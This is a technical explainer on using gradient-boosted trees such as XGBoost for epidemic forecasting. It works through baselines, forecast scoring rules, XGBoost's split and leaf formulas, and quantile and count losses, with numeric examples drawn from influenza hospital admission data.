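# Gradient-Boosted Trees for Epidemic Forecasting: When XGBoost Beats Simpler Models and How It Overfits

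## Epidemic counts, classical forecasts and boosted trees

Epidemic forecasting estimates how many cases, hospital admissions or deaths a disease will cause over the coming weeks or months. Health agencies use these forecasts to plan beds, staff and public warnings. The usual statistical tools are linear models that predict a series from its own recent past. Forecasters have used ARIMA, the best known of these models, for influenza, malaria and haemorrhagic fever. Gradient-boosted trees are a newer alternative from machine learning. They add up many small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the error left by the trees before it. Most people use them through the software libraries XGBoost and LightGBM.

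Gradient boosting had a strong record in other fields before epidemiologists adopted it. Most of the top entrants in M5, a retail sales forecasting competition, used it, as Ray, Wang and colleagues note in *Flusion* (2024). But M5 supplied thousands of daily sales series, while an epidemiologist often has a single series of a few hundred numbers or fewer. Boosted trees can learn nonlinear patterns, but they need examples to do so, and a short, noisy series contains few real patterns and many accidental ones. Published results are mixed on whether the ability to learn nonlinear patterns outweighs the risk of fitting accidental ones.

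### The data

A surveillance series is a sequence of disease counts or rates that health authorities report at regular intervals, usually weekly or monthly. US influenza hospital admissions are a typical but awkward example. Ray and colleagues built their model, Flusion, for FluSight, the influenza forecasting challenge that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs each season. The task was to forecast weekly admissions with confirmed influenza in every state, as recorded in the national reporting system NHSN. Influenza reporting there began in 2020, and the COVID-19 pandemic then kept influenza very low for two years. By the autumn of 2023, the series therefore contained only one season that looked like ordinary influenza.

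The newest numbers are also the least reliable. In the 2023/24 season, NHSN published data each Wednesday, running up to the previous Saturday, and teams submitted forecasts the same day for the current week and the three after it. FluSight numbers these horizons 0 to 3, although even horizon 0 is one week past the last data point. Hospitals report late and correct their reports, so Wednesday's figure can differ from the final one. In the first week of that season, the organisers marked their data as tentative, and Ray and colleagues hedged by combining forecasts made with and without the latest value. In mid-December the release lacked full reports from Massachusetts, and the CDC announced that it would not score forecasts for the state that week. Such revisions also make it easy to test a model unfairly on past seasons, by giving it corrected figures that forecasters did not have at the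 time.

What the counts measure can also change over time. FluSurv-NET, an older American system that counts admissions with a positive influenza test at selected hospitals, missed more influenza in its early seasons than in later ones because testing changed. If a model is fitted to the raw counts, the growth it learns will partly be growth in testing. Small counts are also noisy, even with perfect reporting. If patients fall ill independently of one another, a place with an expected nine admissions a week will record anything from about three to fifteen by chance.

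Epidemic series are also short. Ten years of monthly reports make 120 rows. A model that uses the same month of the previous year as an input loses the first twelve, which leaves 108 rows and only nine Januaries. Weekly reporting over the same decade gives about 520 rows, but they add less information than their number suggests, because neighbouring weeks are very similar and there are still only ten winters. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, list very short history among the characteristics that make time series harder than other machine-learning problems.

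### The simple rivals

The simplest forecast, called the naive baseline, repeats the last observed value. If a state had 100 admissions last week, the forecast is 100 for each of the next two weeks. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that this is, in theory, the best possible forecast for a random walk, a series in which each value equals the previous one plus an unpredictable step. They add that any model that appears to do better on such a series has done so by chance. Epidemics are not random walks, because current infections cause new ones and a rise tends to continue for a while, but the last value is often close over a week or two.

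FluSight's official baseline is a version of this forecast with an uncertainty range. It collects all past week-to-week changes in admissions, adds a copy of each with the sign reversed, and draws repeatedly from this set to simulate the coming weeks. The central forecast stays flat while the range around it widens.

A seasonal naive baseline repeats the value from the same season a year earlier, so its forecast for this January is last January's count. It does well when the season returns on time and at a similar size, but badly when the peak moves by a month. Hewamalage and colleagues regard it as the minimum comparison for seasonal series. They criticize papers at leading machine-learning conferences, some of them prize-winning, for claiming success on long-range seasonal forecasts after beating only non-seasonal models.

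Next comes linear autoregression, which predicts the series from a weighted sum of its own recent values. In the notation of OTexts' *ARIMA models*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, an autoregressive model of order $p$ is

$$y_t = c + \sum_{i=1}^{p} \phi_i \, y_{t-i} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $y_t$ is the count in week $t$, the sum runs over the $p$ weeks before it, $c$ is a constant, the $\phi$'s are weights estimated from the data and $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise. Suppose the fit gives $c = 10$, $\phi_1 = 1.3$ and $\phi_2 = -0.4$, and admissions have just gone from 80 to 100. The forecast is 10 + 130 − 32 = 108. The negative weight looks odd until one rearranges the sum: it amounts to 0.9 of the latest level plus 0.4 of the latest rise, plus the constant. To look further ahead, the forecaster feeds 108 back in as if it had been observed and repeats the calculation.

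ARIMA adds two things to autoregression. The first is differencing, which replaces each value with its change from the previous value, so that 80, 100, 130 becomes 20, 30. Autoregression works best on a series that hovers around a stable level. Epidemic counts rarely do, but their changes often come closer to doing so. The model forecasts the next change, and the forecaster adds it to the last observed value. As Hewamalage and colleagues remark, anyone can also difference a series before giving it to a machine-learning model, and comparisons that credit only ARIMA with the ability to handle a shifting level have overlooked this.

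ARIMA also adds terms for recent forecast errors. If last week's forecast was 10 too low and the weight on that error is 0.4, this week's forecast goes up by 4. An ARIMA($p,d,q$) model differences the series $d$ times and forecasts from $p$ past values and $q$ past errors. The naive baseline is ARIMA(0,1,0) without a constant, which differences the series once and predicts no change.

SARIMA adds seasonal terms to ARIMA. It can subtract the value from twelve months earlier as well as last month's, and it can include values and errors from a year ago. One common form, ARIMA(1,1,1)(1,1,1) with a period of twelve, has four weights to estimate. Taking both differences uses up the first 13 months of the series, so a ten-year monthly record leaves 107 rows, which is plenty for estimating four weights.

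The autoregressive part of Flusion used data from the previous eight weeks and a marker for the weeks around Christmas. Although it was linear and had only 24 weights, Ray and colleagues judged that estimating them from one past season in one place would "likely be infeasible", so they made all locations share the same weights.

### Trees, boosting and overfitting

A regression tree divides past weeks into groups with a series of yes-or-no splits on its inputs, called features. Its forecast for a new week is the average outcome in the group where that week falls. The invented tree below uses two years of weekly data to forecast next week's admissions from two features.

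| Last week's admissions | Change from the week before | Past weeks in the group | Forecast for next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | Any | 64 | 22 |
| 50 or more | No rise | 21 | 71 |
| 50 or more | Rise | 19 | 118 |

The software that builds such a tree tries every possible cut-off for every feature, keeps the split that reduces the error most, and repeats the process within each group. For the week with 100 admissions, up from 80, this tree forecasts 118, compared with 108 from the autoregression. The autoregression adds 0.4 of any rise to its forecast, at any time of year. The tree uses the direction of change only once admissions have reached 50, so a rise from 5 to 10 in midsummer has no effect on its forecast. This is an example of the non-linear patterns that trees can capture, and it is a sensible one for influenza.

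The first tree has only three possible forecasts, so boosting adds more trees to correct its errors. Suppose the week after the one with 100 admissions turned out to have 148. The first tree forecast 118, which was 30 too low. The software computes this error for every past week and fits a second small tree to the errors. If the first tree was too low by 20 on average in the weeks before Christmas, the second might add 20 to the forecasts for those weeks, raising this one from 118 to 138. The software then fits a third tree to the remaining errors, and so on, often for hundreds of rounds. The final forecast is the sum of all the trees. In practice, the libraries add only a fraction of each correction to keep any single tree from having too much influence.

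The procedure has no natural stopping point. Suppose a hospital cleared a backlog of old reports one week in March, and its count jumped to 140 for reasons unrelated to influenza. The week before, it had 62 admissions, down 3. Given enough splits, a tree can put the March week in its own group and reproduce the 140 exactly. This lowers its error on past data, but the next time admissions stand at 62, down 3, it will forecast 140 again, which is absurdly high. A model overfits when it fits accidents in the training data like this one and becomes less accurate on new data as a result. A tree with a separate group for every week would have no error on past data and be nearly useless for forecasting.

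Rahman, Chowdhury and Amrin (2022), in *Accuracy comparison of ARIMA and XGBoost forecasting models in predicting the incidence*, fitted both models to several stretches of daily COVID-19 data from Bangladesh and tested each on the days that followed. For confirmed cases, averaged over seven trials, XGBoost's error was 53 cases on the training days and 3,110 on the test days, while ARIMA's was 194 and 2,764. Part of XGBoost's increase came from a change in the epidemic's course between training and test, which also raised ARIMA's error sharply, rather than from overfitting. But XGBoost fitted the training data much more closely and still forecast less accurately, so a forecaster who looked only at training error would have chosen the worse model.

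Linear models can also overfit, as the concern over 24 weights shows, but they are less prone to it because a few weights cannot fit one unusual week in March. This rigidity helps when data are scarce but hurts when the true pattern is nonlinear. The case for boosted trees therefore depends on having enough data to distinguish a nonlinear pattern from noise.

### How forecasters keep score

The later evidence comes in half a dozen different scores, and they do not always agree. Three of them compare a single forecast $\hat{y}_t$ with the reported value $y_t$ over $n$ weeks:

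$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum |y_t - \hat{y}_t| \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2} \qquad \text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum \left|\frac{y_t - \hat{y}_t}{y_t}\right|$$

MAE, RMSE and MAPE stand for mean absolute error, root mean squared error and mean absolute percentage error. The five weeks of data below are invented, and the last week is in summer.

| Week | Forecast | Reported | Absolute error | Percentage error |
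|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 44 | 4 | 9% |
| 2 | 55 | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| 3 | 80 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 4 | 90 | 87 | 3 | 3% |
| 5 (July) | 5 | 1 | 4 | 400% |

Over the first four weeks the absolute errors add up to 32, so the MAE is 8 admissions. The RMSE is higher, at 10.6, because squaring gives extra weight to the one large miss in week 3. A model trained to minimise squared error aims to predict the mean of the possible outcomes, while one trained to minimise absolute error aims to predict the median. For epidemic counts the median is usually lower, because occasional huge weeks pull up the mean. Hewamalage and colleagues object to ranking models by MAE when researchers have trained only their preferred model to minimise it.

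MAPE over the same four weeks is about 11%. Adding the July week, when the forecast was off by only 4 admissions, lowers the MAE to 7.2 but raises the MAPE to 89%. MAPE is undefined when a reported value is zero. Teaching slides on forecast evaluation from DHIS2, a health-data platform, list using MAPE on data with zeros as a common mistake, yet it remains common in disease forecasting. The Bangladesh results show how misleading MAPE can be. In one test period for deaths, ARIMA had an MAE of 5.4 deaths a day and a MAPE of 154%. In another, its MAE was 90.7 but its MAPE was only 48%. Forecasting zero deaths every day gives a MAPE of 100%, which would have beaten ARIMA's in the first period.

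Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed a replacement, the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). It divides a model's MAE by the average error that the naive baseline makes, one step ahead, within the training data:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE}}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} |y_t - y_{t-1}|}$$

where $T$ is the length of the training data. If admissions moved by 10 from week to week on average in training, an MAE of 8 gives a MASE of 0.8. For seasonal data the denominator can use the value from a year earlier instead. Small counts do no damage here, since the division is by typical movement and not by any single week. There is a trap in reading it, however. The yardstick comes from the past and looks one step ahead, so a four-week forecast in a violent season can have a MASE of 2 and still be better than the naive forecast for the same weeks.

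Hospital planners also need to know how wrong a forecast may be, and the forecasting contests therefore ask for quantiles. A 90% quantile of 120 admissions states that the count has a 90% chance of coming in at or below 120. The quantile loss, or pinball loss, scores a quantile $q$ at level $\alpha$ against the outcome $y$:

$$\text{QL}_\alpha(q, y) = \alpha \max(y - q, 0) + (1-\alpha)\max(q - y, 0)$$

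If 100 admissions arrive, a 90% quantile forecast of 120 is 20 too high, and the loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2. If 140 arrive, the forecast is 20 too low, and the loss is 0.9 × 20 = 18. Because the loss weights under-prediction nine times as heavily as over-prediction, the forecast that minimizes average loss over many weeks is the number that the outcome exceeds one time in ten, which is the 90% quantile.

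The weighted interval score (WIS) is twice the average of these losses. Suppose a forecast gives 70, 90 and 120 as its 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles, and 100 admissions arrive. The losses are 3, 5 and 2, so the WIS is 20/3, or about 6.7. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020), which set out the score for COVID-19 forecasts, shows that WIS is also a weighted sum of the widths of the prediction intervals and the penalties for outcomes outside them. Being vague can therefore raise the score, as can being wrong. When the forecast is only a median, WIS equals the absolute error. FluSight uses 23 quantiles, the median and the two ends of 11 intervals. Like MAE, WIS is measured in admissions, so large places dominate an average, which is why Ray and colleagues left national totals out of their comparison of state forecasts.

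*EpiFlow* (2026), a study of wastewater signals in disease forecasting, calls WIS the de facto standard in the field. Most contest results appear as relative WIS. Some teams skip hard weeks or states, so the calculation compares models two at a time on the forecasts that both submitted. It computes the ratio of their average scores, takes the geometric mean of each model's ratios, and divides it by the baseline model's mean. Where every team forecasts everything, the result is close to the plain ratio of a model's WIS to the baseline's. A value of 0.8 means an error roughly a fifth smaller than the baseline's. Ray and colleagues used FluSight's flat forecast as the baseline and *EpiFlow* used ARIMA, so a 0.8 in one is not equivalent to a 0.8 in the other.

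Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a stated prediction interval. About 95 of every hundred 95% intervals should contain the outcome. ARIMA intervals tend to contain fewer, according to OTexts, because the standard calculation ignores uncertainty in the estimated weights and in the choice of model. Flusion's intervals, by contrast, were too wide on average. Coverage is of little use alone, since an interval from zero to a million admissions would achieve 100% coverage but have a very poor WIS.

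## How XGBoost builds a forecast from many small trees

Gradient boosting fits each tree to the errors of the trees before it. XGBoost adds a penalty on complexity, which affects both the size of each correction and the choice of splits. Each tree sorts its rows into final groups called leaves. The penalty has the most effect on small leaves, and most leaves are small when the whole series has 108 rows.

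The XGBoost library's tutorial, *Introduction to Boosted Trees*, traces the term "gradient boosting" to a paper by the statistician Jerome Friedman. In *XGBoost*, Chen and Guestrin (2016) took the use of second derivatives from related work by Friedman and colleagues, and described their own changes to the penalty as minor. Their main achievement was engineering a system fast enough to train on billions of rows. They found that 17 of the 29 winning solutions that the competition site Kaggle published in 2015 used XGBoost. Speed hardly matters for an epidemic series of a few hundred rows, which any boosting library can fit in seconds.

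### The starting prediction and the gradients

Training starts with the same prediction for every row. Under squared error, this is the average of the target. Before version 2.0 the default was 0.5, but the *Intercept* page of XGBoost's documentation says that newer versions estimate the value from the data. The old default did little harm in long training runs but could matter in short ones. If admissions average 100 and each tree closes a tenth of the remaining gap, a model that starts from 0.5 reaches only about 65 after ten trees.

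The table below shows six invented weeks, sorted by their only feature, the previous week's admissions. The outcomes average 12, so every week starts with a prediction of 12. The residual is the outcome minus the prediction. The search for splits will use the last column.

| Last week's admissions | Admissions to predict | Residual | Gain from a cut after this row (λ = 1, γ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
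| 7 | 9 | −3 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 10 | −2 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 11 | −1 | 9.0 |
| 13 | 13 | 1 | 6.7 |
| 14 | 14 | 2 | 3.0 |
| 16 | 15 | 3 | (no rows left) |

For each row $i$, the software computes two numbers from the loss, the formula that measures how bad a prediction is. The gradient $g_i$ is the slope of the loss as the prediction changes. The second derivative $h_i$ is the rate at which that slope itself changes. Under half squared error,

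$$l(y_i,\hat y_i) = \tfrac12 (y_i-\hat y_i)^2, \qquad g_i = \hat y_i - y_i, \qquad h_i = 1$$

where $y_i$ is the outcome and $\hat y_i$ the current prediction. The gradient is just the residual with its sign reversed. For the week with 9 admissions it is +3, which means that raising the prediction would make the loss worse.

The second derivative helps set the size of the correction. Newton's method, a standard way to find the lowest point of a curve, moves by the slope divided by the second derivative. According to Google's online course page *Gradient boosting (optional unit)*, a boosting library can use this step only to set the leaf values of a finished tree, or also to choose the splits. XGBoost does both. To use a different loss, a user only has to supply new formulas for $g_i$ and $h_i$.

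### The penalty and the leaf values

XGBoost looks for trees that make the following total small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} l(y_i,\hat y_i) + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\gamma\, T_k + \tfrac12 \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{T_k} w_{kj}^2\right)$$

The training data has $n$ rows, and the model has $K$ trees. Tree $k$ has $T_k$ leaves, and its leaf $j$ adds $w_{kj}$ to the prediction for any row that lands there. The first sum measures the fit to the training data. The rest is the penalty, where $\gamma$ is a fixed amount for each leaf and $\lambda$ sets the weight on large leaf values. By default, $\gamma$ is 0 and $\lambda$ is 1.

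Nobody can search through all possible sets of trees, so the software adds one tree at a time and leaves the earlier ones alone. It approximates each row's loss by a parabola with slope $g_i$ and second derivative $h_i$. All rows in a leaf receive the same correction $w$, so their parabolas add up to a single one. The leaf's contribution to the total, apart from a constant, is

$$G w + \tfrac12 (H+\lambda) w^2 + \gamma$$

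where $G$ is the sum of the gradients in the leaf and $H$ the sum of the second derivatives. This is lowest at

$$w = -\frac{G}{H+\lambda}$$

and its value there is $-\tfrac12 G^2/(H+\lambda) + \gamma$. Under half squared error, $-G$ is the sum of the residuals and $H$ is the number of rows. With $\lambda = 0$ the leaf value is therefore the plain average of the residuals, as in the simpler account of boosting. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 has the same effect as adding one imaginary row with a residual of zero. It shrinks the value of a 50-row leaf by 2%, that of a three-row leaf by a quarter, and that of a one-row leaf by half.

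### The search for splits

To compare possible splits, XGBoost computes how much each one would lower the total. Each group of rows has a score $S = G^2/(H+\lambda)$. If a cut divides a parent group $P$ into a left group $L$ and a right group $R$, the gain is

$$\text{Gain} = \tfrac12\,(S_L + S_R - S_P) - \gamma$$

The formula adds the scores of the two new leaves, then subtracts the score of the leaf they replace and $\gamma$ for the extra leaf.

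The software sorts the rows by a feature and moves the cut from left to right, adding each row's $g_i$ and $h_i$ to the left-hand totals, so one pass evaluates every cut on that feature. It repeats this for all features and keeps the best cut. By default, XGBoost saves time by grouping a feature's values into at most 256 bins and trying only the cuts between bins. With 108 rows, every value can have its own bin, so the grouping skips essentially no cuts.

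In the six weeks above, the best cut falls between 10 and 13. The three weeks on the left have gradients of 3, 2 and 1, so $G_L = 6$ and $H_L = 3$. On the right, $G_R = -6$ and $H_R = 3$, so the parent group has $G_P = 0$ and $H_P = 6$. With $\lambda = 1$,

$$\text{Gain} = \frac12\left[\frac{36}{4} + \frac{36}{4} - \frac{0}{7}\right] - \gamma = 9 - \gamma$$

The leaf values are −6/4 = −1.5 and 6/4 = +1.5, while the plain averages of the residuals are −2 and +2. The software rejects the split if $\gamma$ is larger than 9. But the gain is in squared admissions, so a hospital with residuals ten times as large would have a gain of 900. A $\gamma$ of 10 would block every split in the small hospital and have almost no effect in the large one.

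The tutorial uses the full squared error instead of the half version used here. This doubles every $g_i$ and $h_i$, and changes the leaf values with $\lambda = 1$ to ±12/7, or about ±1.71. The half version fits the library's behaviour. XGBoost's parameter guide equates the minimum $H$ in a leaf with a minimum number of rows under squared error, which is true only if each row has $h_i = 1$.

After the first cut, the software tries to split each side again, but in the example $\lambda$ prevents any further splits. Separating the week with 9 admissions from those with 10 and 11 would have a gain of −0.75, and separating the week with 11 from the other two would have a gain of −0.08. The tree therefore stops at two leaves, even though the default settings allow six levels of splits. With $\lambda = 0$, both gains would be +0.75, and the tree would keep growing until every week had its own leaf.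 So $\lambda$ discourages small leaves as well as shrinking the corrections.

Chen and Guestrin call this search greedy because it takes the best cut at each step without considering later cuts. It can therefore miss a pattern that depends on two features together. Suppose a disease is common in wet weeks in the north and dry weeks in the south but rare otherwise, and the data contain equal numbers of all four combinations of weather and region. Neither a cut on rainfall nor a cut on region has any gain by itself, so the tree never combines them. Real data are seldom so evenly balanced, and a small accidental imbalance is usually enough for the tree to make the first cut.

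XGBoost can handle missing values, which are common in surveillance data, without special preparation. At each split, it tries sending the rows with a missing value left and then right, and keeps the direction with the higher gain. This helps when a state fails to report for a week. But if a feature is missing in only two or three training weeks, those weeks determine the direction for all later gaps.

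### The learning rate and the next tree

XGBoost then multiplies the leaf values by the learning rate $\eta$ before adding them to the predictions. With $\eta = 0.1$, the six predictions of 12 move by 0.15, to 11.85 for the three quiet weeks and 12.15 for the three busy ones. With the library's default of 0.3, they would move by 0.45. Chen and Guestrin credit Friedman with this scaling and note that smaller steps leave room for later trees to improve the model.

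The software then recomputes the gradients and builds the next tree. The residuals are −2.85, −1.85 and −0.85 on the left, and the same numbers with positive signs on the right. The best cut is still between 10 and 13, but separating the −0.85 week from its two neighbours now has a gain of 0.012, which is barely above zero but enough for a split when $\gamma = 0$. The same happens on the right, so the second tree has four leaves instead of two. Even a $\gamma$ of 0.1 would have prevented these extra splits.

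After $K$ rounds, the forecast for a week with features $x$ is

$$\hat y = b + \eta \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x)$$

where $b$ is the starting prediction and $f_k(x)$ is the value of the leaf that the week reaches in tree $k$. These values come from past errors and stay constant within each leaf, which is why boosted trees cannot extend a trend beyond the levels in their training data.

By the same arithmetic, $\lambda$ and the learning rate limit how far one tree moves a prediction toward an outlier. Suppose a hospital clears a backlog and one week ends up 6 admissions above its prediction. With squared error, XGBoost's default settings allow a leaf to contain a single row, so a tree can isolate that week. The leaf's value is 6/1 = 6 with $\lambda = 0$ and 6/2 = 3 with $\lambda = 1$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the tree raises that week's prediction by 0.6 or 0.3, respectively.

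Later trees can isolate the same week again. If they all do, with $\lambda = 1$ each removes 5% of the remaining residual, so half of it is gone after 14 trees and nearly all of it after 100. If a group of 50 weeks is also 6 above its predictions on average, perhaps because the model does not yet capture the effect of Christmas, each tree removes almost 10% of the remaining error, and half of it is gone after seven trees. The penalty slows the fitting of one week's chance error more than the fitting of a shared pattern, but it does not prevent either, so the number of trees matters as much as the penalty.

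### Counts

Squared error is an odd choice for disease counts. It treats a miss of 10 admissions the same way in a week with 1,000 as in a week with 5, and nothing in it rules out a negative forecast. The usual alternative is a loss based on the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events and has a variance equal to its mean. The trees then add up to the logarithm of the expected count. If $F_i$ is that sum for row $i$ and $\mu_i = e^{F_i}$ is the expected count, then, leaving out a term that does not depend on the prediction,

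$$l = \mu_i - y_i F_i, \qquad g_i = \mu_i - y_i, \qquad h_i = \mu_i$$

The forecast can no longer be negative, and each tree's correction multiplies the forecast instead of adding to it. A leaf value of 0.1 raises the forecast by about 10%, whether the forecast was 5 or 1,000.

The gradient is still the prediction minus the outcome, but the right step size also depends on the second derivative. Course notes from NYU (2021) describe a simpler recipe that leaves it out, fitting a tree to the differences $y_i - \mu_i$ by least squares and adding about a tenth of it to the current sum. Suppose three weeks have 100 expected admissions each and reported counts of 110, 120 and 130. The average difference is 20, so the recipe adds 2 to the logarithm of the forecast, which multiplies the forecast by 7.4. XGBoost divides the sum of the differences by the sum of the second derivatives plus 1, which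 gives 60/(300 + 1), or about 0.2, and a tenth of that raises the forecast by 2%. The simple recipe moves the forecast in the right direction, but it would need a far smaller step at counts of this size.

Newton's method can take far too large a step when an outbreak begins. If the model expected 10 cases and 100 came in, a leaf containing only that week would have a value of 90/11, or about 8.2, which before shrinkage would multiply the forecast by more than 3,000. XGBoost therefore caps leaf values at 0.7 by default under this loss, so a single leaf can at most roughly double a forecast. An older file in the library's source code, *regression_obj.cu* (Chen and Chen), also multiplies the second derivative by $e^{0.7}$, or about 2, which roughly halves ordinary steps as well.

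Changing the loss also changes the penalty's effect. Under squared error, $H$ is the number of rows, but under the Poisson loss it grows with the expected number of cases. With the doubling in that code, a single week with 100 expected admissions has an $H$ of about 200, so a $\lambda$ of 1 hardly shrinks its leaf value. In a quiet summer with 0.1 expected cases a week, five weeks together barely reach the default minimum $H$ of 1 for a leaf. The default settings therefore give much less protection against one strange winter week than they do under squared error.

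The documentation describes an offset for comparing places with different populations. The user supplies the logarithm of each place's population as a fixed starting value, and the trees then learn the rate per person.

The Poisson option returns only an expected count. Epidemic counts usually vary more than a Poisson distribution allows because infections cause further infections. An interval calculated from the expected count alone therefore tends to be too narrow.

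### Quantiles

Boosted trees can be trained to predict the quantiles that contests require by minimising the pinball loss. For the quantile at level $\alpha$, the gradient is $-\alpha$ when the outcome is above the prediction and $1-\alpha$ when it is below. The loss consists of two straight lines with these slopes, so its second derivative is zero along each line and undefined at the point where they meet.

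This breaks the formula for leaf values. With $H = 0$ and $\lambda = 0$, the software would have to divide by zero. With $\lambda = 1$, the result isn't useful because it ignores how far the weeks are above the forecast. For example, if a leaf contains 20 weeks that are all above the current 90% quantile, then $G = -18$ and the leaf value is 18, whether each week is above the forecast by one admission or by a thousand.

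For several years XGBoost used a workaround for quantile loss. In *test_quantile_obj.cc*, a test file from version 3.0, the gradients for the 60% quantile are −0.6 and 0.4, as the theory requires, but each second derivative is set to 1. That was enough to choose the splits, and XGBoost then replaced the leaf values with ones based on the actual errors in each leaf. According to a copy of the change log, it did this because the loss lacks proper second derivatives. XGBoost used the same method for absolute error, the loss for the median. Version 3.4 dropped this method in August 2026, according to *3.4.1 Patch Release (Aug 14, 2026)* (2026), and now uses smooth approximations of both losses, which have a usable second derivative near the kink. The same data and settings can therefore produce different quantiles after the change, so a forecaster who compares seasons should keep to one version.

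Under the exact pinball loss, the gradients depend only on whether an outcome is above or below the forecast. This makes the median fairly robust, because a week with a huge backlog counts the same as any other week above the forecast. The outer quantiles, including the 90% and 99% quantiles that FluSight requires, are more fragile. In a leaf with ten weeks, the two or three highest values determine the 90% quantile, and there is almost no information about the 99% quantile.

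Quantiles from boosted trees can also cross. XGBoost's *Releases* page explains that the library grows one tree per quantile in each round, and that by default these trees can choose different splits. Suppose the trees for the median raise the forecast when last week's admissions exceeded 60, but those for the 90% quantile have no such split. In a busy week the median forecast may then be 100 and the 90% quantile 95, which is impossible for a real distribution. XGBoost's official example, *Prediction Intervals with Quantile and Expectile Regression*, warns of this. EXGBoost's *Prediction Intervals using Quantile Regression*, a guide for users of the programming language Elixir, uses three separately trained models and also warns that the median may fall outside the interval.

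Sorting two crossed quantile forecasts into the right order is easy and always lowers their summed pinball loss. Here the median becomes 95 and the 90% quantile becomes 100. If 110 admissions arrive, the summed loss falls from 18.5 to 16.5, and it falls by 2 for any other outcome too. Sorting does not make the quantiles accurate, though. If they cross often, the data are probably too thin to estimate them separately.

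XGBoost 3.3 added expectiles, which come from an asymmetric squared error with a usable second derivative. The library's expectiles do not cross. But an expectile is a kind of mean, and the 90% expectile generally differs from the 90% quantile, so a forecaster cannot submit it to a contest in place of the quantile.

### LightGBM and CatBoost

LightGBM, which a team at Microsoft described in 2017, uses much the same formulas but grows its trees in a different order. By default, XGBoost completes one level of a tree before it starts the next, whereas LightGBM always splits the leaf with the highest gain. LightGBM can therefore grow one branch much deeper than the others, for example to isolate a handful of extreme winter weeks. XGBoost offers this leaf-wise growth as an option.

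On short series, differences between LightGBM and XGBoost at their default settings come largely from the minimum leaf size, which matters more than the order of growth. LightGBM requires 20 rows in each leaf, so a tree for 108 monthly rows can have at most five leaves, and LightGBM could not split the six-week example at all. If the outlier with a residual of 6 shares a leaf with 19 weeks whose residuals are zero, the leaf value is 0.3, even though LightGBM's default $\lambda$ is 0. XGBoost can isolate the outlier and give it a value of 3.

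CatBoost, from the Russian company Yandex, changes how residuals are computed. In ordinary boosting, the residual for a week comes from trees that have already trained on that week, so it is usually smaller than the error on a new week would be. With fewer rows, each one has more influence on its own prediction. CatBoost's ordered boosting puts the rows in a random order and computes each residual from a model fitted only to the rows that come before it. Because this order is random rather than chronological, a residual for January can still depend on data from the following March, so ordered boosting does not replace a test that keeps future data out of training. CatBoost also builds symmetric trees by default, which use the same cut across a whole level, so a tree with six levels has only six different cuts.

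## Choosing what the trees predict

A forecaster can train gradient-boosted trees to predict next week's admissions, their change since last week, a growth rate or a transformed count. The choice matters more for trees than for linear models, because it determines whether a forecast can exceed the highest count in the training data.

### Why trees cannot continue a trend

Because leaf values are constant, a tree whose highest cut on last week's admissions is at 150 gives the same forecast whether last week had 200 admissions or 20,000. Adding trees does not help, because each one is flat beyond its own highest cut, so their sum is flat beyond the highest cut of all. With a single feature, the forecast for a new week equals the fitted value of some training week. With several features, an unfamiliar combination of leaves can add up to somewhat more than any past count, but the forecast stops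 rising once every feature has passed its last cut. The same limit applies when a disease falls below the levels in the training data.

*Improved Sales Forecasting using Trend and Seasonality Decomposition with LightGBM* (2023) gives trees' inability to extrapolate beyond the range of their training data as a reason not to use them to forecast a retailer's total daily sales, which rose steadily over 1,941 days. Epidemic case counts can leave their previous range much faster than those sales did, sometimes within a week.

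### Four targets for one outbreak

Suppose an outbreak doubles each week, with 50, 100, 200 and 400 cases so far. A model that predicts next week's count from this week's has three training rows: 50 leads to 100, 100 to 200, and 200 to 400. When this week's count is 400, the trees use the same leaves as for 200, so they forecast 400, the largest outcome in the training data, instead of the true 800.

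The table below compares this model with three others that predict a change. Each set of trees uses one feature, this week's count, and enough boosting rounds to fit its training rows almost exactly. It trains once, on the first four weeks, then forecasts one week ahead as the outbreak slows and then starts to decline.

| Week | Reported | Trees on the level | Trees on the difference | Trees on the change in fourth root | Trees on the log ratio | Naive baseline |
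|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 800 | 400 | 600 | 722 | 800 | 400 |
| 6 | 1,200 | 400 | 1,000 | 1,322 | 1,600 | 800 |
| 7 | 1,300 | 400 | 1,400 | 1,894 | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| 8 | 1,100 | 400 | 1,500 | 2,035 | 2,600 | 1,300 |
| MAE | | 700 | 225 | 432 | 750 | 275 |

The differences in training are 50, 100 and 200, so the second model can add at most 200 to the latest count. It can reach new heights, but only in steps it has already seen. The log ratio is

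$$r_t = \log\frac{y_{t+1}}{y_t}, \qquad \hat y_{t+1} = y_t\, e^{\hat r_t}$$

and here it equals log 2, about 0.69, in every row. The starting prediction is already right, the residuals are zero and the trees have nothing to add. The forecast for week 5 is exactly 800. After that the model goes on doubling, because it has never seen an outbreak slow down, and over the four weeks it does slightly worse than the model stuck at 400. The naive baseline beats both.

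Until the slowdown enters the training data, a linear autoregression on the logarithms gives the same forecasts as the log-ratio trees. It fits $\log y_{t+1} = c + \phi \log y_t$, and the three rows lie exactly on the line with $\phi = 1$ and $c = \log 2$. Refitted after week 7, the line has a slope of 0.84, so it forecasts slower growth at higher counts, but it still forecasts about 1,730 cases for week 8. Trees that fit every row closely put 1,300 in the same leaf as 1,200, where growth was 8%, and forecast about 1,410. This is closer to the true 1,100, but it is based on a single week. In a larger outbreak the following year, the same leaf would forecast a stall at 1,200 cases for no good reason.

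The ranking in the table depends on when this outbreak turned. A real model would also train on earlier seasons and could learn from them that growth fades after some weeks. Predicting the change lets the forecast go outside the range of the training data, but the trees still need examples of turning points to predict one.

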